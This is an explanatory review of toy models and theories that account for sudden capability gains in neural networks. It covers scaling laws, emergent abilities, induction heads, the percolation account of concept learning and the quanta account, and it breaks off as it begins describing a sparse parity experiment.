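# Toy models that explain sudden capability gains in neural networks by the learning of structure

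## Smooth loss and sudden abilities: the problem to be explained

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training procedure sets using examples. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, the average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Yet on some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, one model after another scores close to zero until a somewhat larger one does well. These two patterns are hard to reconcile. Several research groups have tried to explain the sudden gains with toy models, which are small artificial datasets or solvable theories in which the researcher knows exactly what there is to learn. In many of these explanations, the network has learned a structure, meaning a regularity in the process that generates the data, such as a grammar rule. Learning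 the structure makes several tasks easier at once.

### Next-token prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error measure, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over many positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. Raising the correct token's probability lowers the loss even if the model's top guess stays wrong.

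Most large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises it through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, while an attention head moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, the head computes a weight for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, then adds to the vector at $i$ a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) uses a simple version in which the weight is $h_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q h_i$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$, and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are learned matrices. Together, the weights form the head's attention pattern.

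### Power-law scaling

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss with power laws. With plentiful data, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters follows $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, where $N_c$ and $\alpha_N$ are fitted constants; equations of the same form hold for the amount of data and for compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Later work usually adds a floor. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

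$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ can stand for parameters, data or compute. The usual reading of the floor $L_\infty$, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) reports, is the entropy of natural text, the part that no predictor could get right. Subtract the floor, put both axes on logarithmic scales, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

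The exponents are small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. If $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, ten times the compute still leaves 89 percent of the excess loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes about a million times the compute. More data also helps little when the model has too few parameters, and vice versa. Within those limits, the power laws hold reliably. The original curves for cross-entropy span more than seven orders of magnitude, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws in compute for ordinary left-to-right language models.

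A developer can use such a curve to forecast a model's loss before training it, but not to predict when the model will start to add correctly.

### Emergent abilities

The common name for these sudden gains comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and is well above chance afterwards. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

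Their arithmetic example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks. The prompt gives the model a couple of worked examples and a new question to answer, with no change to the model's weights. A typical question in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, asks for 556 plus 497. The scores of GPT-3 models stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise sharply at about $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ operations, which corresponds to 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise comes at $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters.

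Under this definition, an ability can count as emergent long before the model masters it. Wei and colleagues report that four- and five-digit addition and subtraction emerge in the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. According to the table in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), when given examples, that model got 80.4 percent of three-digit additions right, 25.5 percent of four-digit ones and 9.3 percent of five-digit ones.

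The threshold for a task also depends on the model. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were near random, while PaLM, a later Google model, was above random with only 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had run the costly experiment needed to separate their effects. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their thresholds are now of historical interest. The pattern of sudden improvement still needs explaining, unless the scoring rule creates it, as critics later objected.

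### Three axes

*Abrupt gain* is a more useful term than *emergence* for comparing explanations, because it is less tied to model size. It means a rise in measured performance concentrated in a short stretch of training time, data or model size, after a stretch with little progress. When performance is plotted against training time, the points are checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training. When it is plotted against dataset size or model size (the number of parameters), each point is a separately trained network.

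An ability can appear suddenly during training without appearing suddenly as network size increases, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that every network sits on a plateau for a while and then learns to add within a few steps, and that the plateau gets gradually shorter as networks get larger. If all the runs stop after the same number of steps, the final scores jump at the smallest size whose plateau ends before the run does. Longer runs would move that jump to smaller networks or remove it. Now suppose instead that networks below a certain size cannot represent the solution, while slightly larger ones approach it gradually over training. The final scores then jump with size, even though no single run contains a jump.

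The curves of Wei and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases. Their plots against compute and against parameters look alike because the two grew roughly in proportion in most model families. They did not plot against the amount of data because many families used the same number of training examples at every model size. They advise treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. Toy experiments can vary one quantity at a time, which is a large part of their appeal.

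### Fresh data and grokking

Even along training time alone, researchers have studied two phenomena that look alike on a plot. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and output the first number unchanged, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). Every training step uses 256 newly drawn sequences, so the network has no fixed dataset to memorise, and the training and test losses are almost equal. Both losses stay on a plateau at first, while the network already gets the first output right because it only has to copy it. Then both drop quickly and the network solves the whole task.

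Grokking is a separate phenomenon. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, fixed datasets generated by algorithms. In some runs, performance on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training examples, and smaller datasets required more training before this happened. The puzzle is why anything changes so late, when the training score is already perfect. When a network trains on fresh data, the question is instead why it makes so little visible progress for so long.

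The fresh-data case is the closer comparison for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that test curves closely follow training curves in typical large-scale training, but not in grokking. An explanation of grokking may still help explain abrupt gains in general, but applying it to a model whose training and test losses fall together would require separate evidence.

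### Induction heads

The standard example in real language models is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied in 34 transformers. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each token's vector. The later head, the induction head proper, can then attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability that the same token comes next. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the two heads predict B after the next A.

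Olsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once the heads have formed, the model gets better at predicting "leys" after "Durs", because the name has already appeared. It also gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't rely on a stored list of common phrases.

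To measure the effect, they compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The difference shows how much the extra context improves the model's predictions. It was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed at that level. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (in the geometric mean). Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump there.

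This gain appears abruptly during training but hardly changes with model size. Its final value was about 0.4 nats across many sizes, except that single-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, never gained much.

The evidence that induction heads cause the gain is strong for small models made only of attention layers, where removing the heads at test time removed almost all of the benefit from context. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token. One-layer models then showed the gain, and deeper models showed it earlier. For large models they had mainly correlational evidence, in some cases from only about 15 checkpoints. They concede that a more general change, such as the network learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

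Two later studies reproduced the event in small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to pick the right label for an item from examples in the context. They first learned to guess between the two labels in the context, stayed at that level for a time, and then jumped to 99.99 percent accuracy as the induction circuit formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal transformer to 19 effective parameters and finds that three of them make up the induction head. Training only those three produced the same sudden drop in loss slightly sooner, so an abrupt gain does not require a large network or many interacting parts.

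Induction heads are unusual in that they help predict so many tokens that their formation shows up in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to the same curve, which leaves open whether the smooth average is the sum of many small jumps.

### Grammars and toy models

Several toy models generate their artificial text with a context-free grammar. Such a grammar is a set of production rules, each of which replaces one symbol by a sequence of lower-level symbols or words, whatever stands around it. Three rules are enough for an example:

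1. S → P *slept*
2. P → *the dog*
3. P → *the cat that* P *chased*

A derivation starts from S and replaces symbols until only words remain. Rules 1 and 2 give "the dog slept". Using rule 3 once between them gives "the cat that the dog chased slept", and using it twice gives "the cat that the cat that the dog chased chased slept", which is awkward but grammatical. Each further use adds one "the cat that" on the left and one "chased" on the right.

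A network that has learned only which words tend to follow each other can predict that "chased" or "slept" may come after "dog", but not which of them the sentence requires. Learning the grammar's rules lets it predict the right one at every depth of nesting, including depths missing from its training data, so one piece of structure improves many predictions together. The grammar also fixes the compositional depth of each sentence, which is the number of rule levels applied one after another, so an experimenter can vary depth while holding everything else constant.

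Knowing the right answer allows experiments that are not possible with real text. In the sum task, Gopalani and Hu knew which positions each output should attend to, so they could multiply the attention weights at those positions during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it, which is causal evidence about their small transformer. In two real language models, Pythia and OLMo, they checked for side effects of the plateau, repetitive output and nearly parallel internal vectors, and found both early in training. This makes the parallel with the small transformer plausible, but it does not test what ends a plateau in the language models.

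A toy model can prove that a given kind of structure is enough to produce an abrupt gain, but not that the same structure causes a gain in a model of real text, because different causes can produce curves of the same shape. For example, the loss can follow a power law even when the data has none, although one popular idea derives the power law in the loss from one in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports on small transformers that predicted random walks on a random graph of 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, with no power law in the graph or in the walks. As the dataset grew, the loss still followed a power law, which fit with a squared error about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential.

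Researchers have proposed five competing explanations for the abrupt gains. The percolation account compares learning to the growth of a random graph. At a certain density of links, scattered clusters of concepts join into one large cluster, and knowledge about some concepts starts to carry over to others. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the quanta account, in which knowledge comes in discrete chunks that a network learns in order of how often they are useful. The Random Hierarchy Model generates data from nested production rules, and researchers use it to study how many examples a network needs before it can detect which sequences are interchangeable at each level. The training account attributes the gains to the search for a solution, since the useful circuit is hard to find and chance affects when a training run finds it. In the scoring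 account, the underlying improvement is gradual but looks like a jump because the test gives no credit for nearly right answers.

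## Connected concepts: the percolation account

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if its curve has the right shape. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, ask for more, because curves can jump for unrelated reasons. In their definition, an ability is emergent along some axis, such as the amount of data, if three things happen:

1. Performance on a task that requires the ability improves discontinuously.
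2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
3. The network learns a regularity of the process that generates the data, and the sudden progress correlates with that learning.

When tasks improve together, the reasoning goes, they probably share something that the network has just learned. In their words, "what is emergent is the learning of a regularity", while an observer sees only the change in abilities. In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, counts as emergent because it helps with many tasks, but even a steep jump on a single task does not.

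The wording changed between versions. The 2024 preprint by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, also titled *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, required "nonlinear" improvement, which many gradual curves would satisfy. It also required the structure to be "instrumental" to the ability, whereas the 2025 version requires only a correlation. Both versions define "structure" or "regularity" only informally, as anything that makes other tasks easier once the network has learned it.

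The percolation account detects a regularity using an order parameter, a quantity from physics that shows whether a particular kind of order has formed. Density distinguishes a liquid from a gas, for example, and the alignment of neighbouring particles distinguishes a crystal from a liquid. For a network that learns a grammar, the order parameter can be the share of its sentences that are grammatical. If the definition is right, a researcher could see which tasks jump together in one training run, work out what they have in common, and build a test for it. That test could then give warning of the same jump in another run.

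### An artificial language with two regularities

Lubana and colleagues built a language whose regularities they knew in advance. A context-free grammar first produces a string of parts of speech. Every sentence has a subject phrase and a verb phrase. The verb phrase may link the subject to a descriptor, as in "the man is tall", or relate it to an object, as in "the man walked to the building". A program then fills each slot with a word. The English words here are illustrative, and the actual vocabulary consists of labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

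The other regularity is a set of type constraints, which limit the words that can appear together. For example, "tall" and "walk" can apply to a man but not to a telephone. The standard version of the language has 900 entities (the subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, split evenly into 10 classes with no overlap, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class.

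The training data contains only a random 15 percent of these valid pairs. Each entity appears with about 270 of its 1,800 valid properties, however long training lasts. To recognize the remaining pairs as valid, the network has to infer that the entity and the property belong to the same class.

Some of these constraints are relative and determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb. Others are descriptive and determine which descriptors an entity can have. The language has only 200 verbs but thousands of descriptors, so the network has far more to learn about descriptors.

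The network, a transformer with two layers and two attention heads in each, trains on three tasks:

- Free generation takes up 80 percent of the data. The network writes any valid sentence.
- Unscrambling takes up 10 percent. The network receives the words of a sentence in random order and has to restore the original.
- Conditional generation takes up the remaining 10 percent. The network receives a few words and has to write a valid sentence that contains them.

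As in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, training data is never reused. Each iteration uses 128 newly generated strings, so the number of iterations also measures the amount of data.

### Grammar, verbs, descriptors

Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds and found that the network learned the language in stages. After about 100 iterations, it began to write grammatical sentences. It still did badly at unscrambling and conditional generation, but the share of words it put in the right position began to rise at the same time.

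At around 1,000 iterations, grammaticality reached its maximum for the first time. The score on relative constraints then jumped from almost zero to almost perfect, and the loss fell on all three tasks. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation also improved suddenly. The gain in unscrambling came from sentences about subjects, verbs and objects, which require no knowledge of descriptors. The network's score on descriptive constraints stayed slightly above 10 percent, the score expected from choosing randomly among ten classes.

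The descriptive score began to climb much later, on the order of 10,000 iterations. It grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations and reached 30 to 35 percent. Slightly later, the network also became better at unscrambling sentences that contain descriptors. Small drops in the loss accompanied these changes, so a strict scoring rule can't fully explain them.

Lubana and colleagues argue that memorised pairs could not produce a score of 30 percent. Their estimate of the best score from memory alone is

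$$\text{Acc} = 0.1 + f \min\left(1,\; \frac{0.25\,B\,t\,|C|}{|E||K|\,R\,f}\right).$$

Here $f = 0.15$ is the share of valid pairs in the data, $B = 128$ is the batch size, and $t$ is the number of iterations. $|C|$, $|E|$ and $|K|$ are the numbers of classes, entities and properties, and $R$ is the number of times the network must see a pair to remember it. The factor 0.25 is the approximate share of sentences with descriptors. (Both versions print a maximum, but only a minimum gives their result.) With $R = 4$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the estimate is 15 percent, and it cannot exceed 25 percent.

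This argument equates the score with the share of valid pairs that the network has learned. But in free generation the network produces the descriptor itself, so a network that wrote only memorised pairs could score far above 25 percent.

The likelihood tests in the preprint are better evidence. Lubana and colleagues measured the probability that the network gave to three sets of grammatical sentences: those with pairs from the training data, those with any valid pairs, and those with pairs that mixed classes. The first two sets became more likely at the same point, with only a very slight advantage for pairs from the data, while the third became much less likely. Pure memorisation would not raise the probability of pairs that never appear in training.

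They also added descriptive properties to the language. This delayed the learning of descriptive constraints and the unscrambling of sentences with descriptors, but had no effect on when the network learned the grammar or the relative constraints. This selective delay is stronger evidence of a connection than matching times alone, but it doesn't prove that learning the descriptive constraints caused the ability to unscramble those sentences. Both could have depended on something else, such as a useful attention pattern.

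### How links become clusters

The percolation model applies only to the descriptive constraints. It uses a bipartite graph, which has entities on one side, properties on the other, and links only between the two sides. Training adds a link whenever an entity and a property appear together in a training sentence.

Suppose that a network has seen that a man can walk and can be stoic, that a lawyer can walk, and that a telephone can ring. With rows for man, lawyer and telephone, and columns for walk, stoic and ring, the links form the matrix

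$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network has never seen a stoic lawyer. However, the lawyer shares a property with the man, and the man can be stoic. Lubana and colleagues represent this inference with

$$T^{(n)} = (DD^\top)^n D.$$

Multiplying by $DD^\top$ corresponds to a trip from an entity to one of its properties and on to another entity with that property. For $n = 1$ the result is

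$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry for lawyer and stoic is now 1, because one path runs from lawyer through walk and man to stoic. The entry for lawyer and ring stays at zero for every $n$, since no path connects them. In the idealised model, the network can accept an unseen pair as soon as any path connects its two members.

Progress is slow at first because a new link between small clusters connects few new pairs. Later, a single link can join two large clusters. If each has 20 entities and 50 properties, one link between them connects 2,000 entity-property pairs that had no path before.

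The density at which a large cluster forms follows from a short argument. Let $p$ be the probability that any given pair has a link, and suppose that we have just reached a property by following a link. It leads on to about $p|E|$ other entities, and each of those leads to about $p|K|$ other properties. The number of newly reached properties therefore grows by a factor of $p|E| \times p|K|$ per round trip. If this factor is below 1, the search soon dies out. If it is above 1, the search can continue until it has reached a sizeable share of the graph. The threshold is where the factor equals 1:

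$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}.$$

Lubana and colleagues derive the same condition from a formula for the average cluster size, which becomes infinite at this density.

For one class of the language, 90 entities and 1,800 properties make 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold density is about 0.0025, or about 402 links. At the threshold, an entity has 4.5 links on average, while about 80 percent of the properties have none. The training data contains about 24,300 of the class's pairs, 60 times as many as the threshold requires. The data always contains enough links, so the timing depends on how quickly the network learns them.

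The transition is continuous, so percolation predicts a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump. Just above the threshold, the size of the large cluster grows from zero in proportion to $(p - p_c)^\beta$ with $\beta = 1$. At twice the threshold density, the large cluster contains about 95 percent of the entities and 35 percent of the properties, according to the standard equations for random graphs.

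The descriptive score showed a bend, which doesn't fit well with a definition that requires discontinuous improvement. The percolation model also doesn't cover the most abrupt event in the experiment, the learning of relative constraints at around 1,000 iterations.

### The exponent

If the network gains links at a steady rate, the transition should come after a number of iterations proportional to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$. To test this, Lubana and colleagues kept the number of entities, $|E|$, fixed and varied the number of properties, $|K|$, from 14,800 to 38,800. They divided the iteration count by $|K|^\alpha$ and looked for the exponent $\alpha$ that makes the curves for different languages bend at the same place. In the preprint, they also repeated the analysis with twice as many entities and with two classes instead of ten.

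| Measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive constraints, free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative constraints, free generation | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Rank of the valid descriptor, unscrambling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy, unscrambling | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The percolation model's main success is the exponent of 0.5 for descriptive constraints. The rank measure, which tracks how high the network ranks a valid descriptor among all possible next words, also supports this exponent. The bend in its curve moved with the same exponent even in the unscrambling task. The network seems to learn the classes on the same schedule in both tasks.

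The evidence is less precise than the table suggests. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the predicted delay grows by a factor of 1.6. Lubana and colleagues judged the exponent by how well the curves lined up, because they found it hard to define an automatic fit for this measure. For the average probability of valid descriptors, they first thought any exponent between 0.5 and 1 might work, then settled on 0.5 after comparing the bends directly. The model also predicts that doubling the number of entities should delay the transition by a factor of 1.4. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on both versions but rescaled the curves only by the number of properties, which doesn't test this prediction.

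Community detection, which the preprint mentions, could also explain the exponent. This is the statistical problem of recovering hidden groups from a random graph. In a bipartite graph, the link density at which recovery becomes possible scales in the same way as the percolation threshold. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore consistent with a network that collects statistical evidence about classes, whether or not it follows paths through a cluster.

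Unscrambling is a bigger problem. An automatic fit to its transition points gave an exponent of 1.4, close to the 1.5 in the table. Yet the number of pairs in the data grows only in proportion to $|K|$, so a network that learned every pair by rote would need an exponent of about 1. Knowing the classes was supposed to make unscrambling easier, but it was harder to reach than rote learning would suggest. Lubana and colleagues don't explain the exponent, but they expect that the network needs extra time to learn a circuit for unscrambling, and that this time depends on the complexity of the language.

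The different exponents also weaken the claim that several tasks improve at the same time. From the smallest language to the largest, the bend in free generation should move by a factor of 1.6 and the bend in unscrambling by a factor of 4.2. The delay between learning the structure and gaining the ability grows with the size of the language. A researcher could use an order parameter to predict that the ability would appear, but not to predict when.

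### The location

An exponent describes how the transition moves, but not where it should occur. The published figures allow a rough check of its location. About a quarter of the sentences contain descriptors, so a batch of 128 gives the network about 32 entity-descriptor pairs. All ten classes together need about 4,025 links to reach the threshold. If seeing a pair once created a link, the network would reach it after about 130 iterations.

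The actual change came far later, at 8 to 80 times the number of iterations in the simple prediction. Lubana and colleagues place it on the order of 10,000 iterations in their main discussion, while their loss curves bend between 1,000 and 7,000 iterations, depending on the number of properties. By 10,000 iterations, the network has seen about 320,000 pairs, counting repeats, drawn from the 243,000 that exist in the data. The graph of seen pairs would have formed its large clusters long before then.

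The network may need to see each pair several times. If each link takes four sightings, the number that Lubana and colleagues assume in their memorisation estimate, the threshold moves to about 7,300 iterations, close to what they observed. But each pair comes up less often in a larger language, so under this rule the transition would move roughly as $|K|^{0.85}$ instead of the predicted $|K|^{0.5}$. Another rule could fit both the timing and the exponent. For instance, if only one sighting in fifty had a lasting effect, the transition would come late and still move as $|K|^{0.5}$. Nobody has measured how many sightings a link takes, so the experiment tested the predicted exponent but not the predicted timing of the transition.

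The attention patterns suggest another possible cause of the delay, the difficulty of training. The network has to use information about the subject to choose a valid descriptor, but in the preprint's recordings, attention from the linking verb and the descriptor to the subject increased substantially only after about 30,000 iterations. The network may have had enough links long before it had a good way to use them.

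The inference rule is also more powerful than anything Lubana and colleagues found inside the network. The match with percolation is exact only if the network can follow paths of any length, and they did not look for a mechanism that does this. *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, called the account a "qualitative theory", which is still a fair description of the longer versions, apart from the exponent for descriptive constraints.

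### One fact that settles many

A more recent paper, *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026), examines the gap between having enough evidence and having learned from it. It studies linear networks, which are simple enough to predict step by step. The theory doesn't use percolation, but it shows in detail how one new fact can make many inferences possible.

The network gives each entity $a$ a position $x_a$ and each relation $r$ a displacement, also written $r$. It has learned the fact that $a$ stands in relation $r$ to $b$ when $x_a + r = x_b$. On a city map, for example, $r_x$ could mean one block east, $r_y$ one block north, and $r_z$ one block diagonally to the north-east. The law $r_z = r_x + r_y$ holds everywhere on the map, but the network must learn it from a sample of facts and then predict diagonal facts that were not in the sample.

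Every fact is a linear equation, and together the equations form a matrix $A$. Rydel analyses the eigenvectors of $H = A^\top A/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of equations. Each eigenvector is a combination of positions and displacements, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the facts constrain that combination. In the simplest network, the error along each eigenvector shrinks independently:

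$$\zeta_k(t) = \zeta_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t/\tau},$$

where $t$ counts passes through the data (epochs) and $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and the number of equations.

The error in a law such as $r_z = r_x + r_y$ is a weighted sum of these terms. If the law depends on an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, the network learns the law slowly. If the eigenvalue is zero, the facts don't determine the law. More training on the same facts will never teach it to the simplest network, and whether deeper networks learn it depends on the training process rather than the facts. In both cases, the network appears to have learned the facts but not how to combine them.

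Rydel tested the slow case with 16 laws in 200 artificial worlds. In the simplest network, the typical time to learn a law ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 epochs. The theory predicted these times from the starting weights alone, with a median error of zero at the resolution of the measurements.

To test the undetermined case, Rydel trained networks on two grids of entities that used the same relations. No fact connected the grids, so the position of one relative to the other was undetermined. The networks correctly answered about one or fewer of 80 questions about pairs of entities in different grids. Rydel added a single fact linking the grids. After 30,000 more epochs, the networks answered between 77.8 and 80 questions correctly on average, depending on their depth. Copies that continued training without the new fact still answered fewer than one correctly.

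The linking fact determined all the answers at once, but the networks took time to learn them. The median time to reach 72 correct answers was 24,082 epochs in the simplest network and 2,250 in the deepest. In 468 of the 600 linked runs, the network temporarily got at least one of 24 earlier facts wrong, and all but one of those runs recovered.

This resembles the moment in percolation when a link joins two large clusters, but Rydel had already built two complete grids and chose the fact that would connect them, whereas clusters in the percolation model grow from random links. Rydel's result does suggest a plausible explanation for the late transition in Lubana and colleagues' experiment. The evidence could have been sufficient after a few hundred iterations, while learning from it took thousands. The theory can't confirm this, because it covers only linear networks and additive relations.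 Rydel leaves the extension to nonlinear networks, including language models, to future work.

### What a test on real models would need

Lubana and colleagues suggested searching the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, for the regularities behind emergent abilities, but they did not do so themselves. Nobody seems to have run such a test since, although one could easily exist in so large a literature. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* nevertheless states that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The evidence for this comes from one small transformer architecture and one family of artificial languages.

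A convincing test would have to predict when in training the capability appears, as well as an exponent. Researchers could choose a class of concepts, such as animals and their properties, count how often each pair appears in the training text, and calculate from the counts when a large cluster should form. They could then test successive checkpoints to find when the model starts to give high probability to true pairs that have not appeared together in its training data. They would also need to measure separately how many times a pair must appear before the model learns it. Otherwise, they could adjust that number afterwards to fit almost any result.

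Real text may also produce a gentler curve than the artificial language. The formula $p_c = 1/\sqrt{|E||K|}$ assumes that links are spread evenly, whereas in ordinary writing a few entities probably have a great many properties and most have few. Lubana and colleagues also derive a threshold for uneven graphs. Suppose that we follow a random link in the full graph of valid pairs. Let $q_E$ be the average number of further links at the entity where we arrive, and $q_K$ the same average for properties. For nodes with varying numbers of links $k$, this is the average of $k(k-1)$ divided by the average of $k$. The large cluster then forms at

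$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q_E\,q_K}},$$

where $p$ is now the share of the valid links that the network has seen. Random links lead to heavily connected entities more often than to others, so a few such entities make $q_E$ large and the cluster forms earlier. If the number of links per node follows a power law $k^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 3 and 4, the growth exponent also changes, to $\beta = 1/(\gamma - 3)$. At $\gamma = 3.5$, for example, the cluster grows with the square of the distance from the threshold. The same process that bends the curve in the artificial language could then look like steady improvement in a language model.

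## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency: the quanta account

The quanta account treats a network's knowledge as separate pieces, each of which the network either has or lacks. It has no links like those in the percolation account, where one new link can make many others within the same class easy to infer. Michaud and colleagues call each piece a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might retrieve a single fact or carry out a procedure, such as the addition needed to continue "2534 + 7261 =".

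The account rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. Each is either learned or not learned, and a network's performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural order. A well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network or dataset gets further down the list.
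3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The use frequency of a quantum is the fraction of training tokens on which it improves the prediction.

Together, these hypotheses would explain how a model can gain abilities suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth. Suppose a quantum lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in a million. Learning it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a nat, too little to notice on a plot. But the model would go from failing to passing a test that depends on that one quantum.

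### From use frequencies to scaling laws

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used. The third hypothesis gives the $k$-th quantum the use frequency

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. This includes a simplification, that each token depends on exactly one quantum. Suppose also that learning a quantum always lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has the average loss

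$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k.$$

For large $n$, an integral approximates the last sum well. Since $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, the result is

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant $a$ is the loss floor, and the excess loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. The result does not depend much on the assumption of equal savings. Michaud and colleagues tried a version in which rarer quanta start from a higher loss, and found the same power law with a small logarithmic correction.

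If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $n = N/C$ quanta. Its excess loss then follows a scaling law in the number of parameters, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For data, assume that the network learns a quantum once the training set contains $\tau$ examples of its use. A dataset of $D$ tokens contains about $D p_k$ examples of the $k$-th quantum. The last quantum to be learned is the one with $D p_n = \tau$, which gives

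$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad L - a \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The data exponent is therefore smaller than the parameter exponent. A model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, but ten times the data provides enough examples to learn fewer than ten times as many, because each further quantum is rarer than the one before.

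If two skills have use frequencies of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ and each needs 1,000 examples, the first appears at about $10^7$ tokens and the second at about $10^9$. Between those points, someone testing only the second skill would see no progress while the amount of data grew a hundredfold. Random variation in the text barely affects when a skill appears, because if a dataset contains 1,000 examples of it on average, the actual number typically differs by only about 3 percent. An earlier theory by Marcus Hutter (2021) assumed that a single example was enough, which makes the timing of each gain much more random.

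The formula for data applies to a fixed dataset that the network reads many times. When all the data is fresh, the number of training steps could be the limit instead. Michaud and colleagues assume that the training signal for a quantum is proportional to how often it is used, so learning it takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$. This again gives the exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

### Five hundred parity problems

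Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on a dataset designed to satisfy its hypotheses, which they call multitask sparse parity. The network takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones at three positions is odd or even. There are 500 versions of this problem, each with three positions chosen at random from 100. The string starts with another 500 digits, exactly one of which is a 1, and the position of that 1 indicates which version to solve. Solving one version doesn't reveal which positions matter in another.

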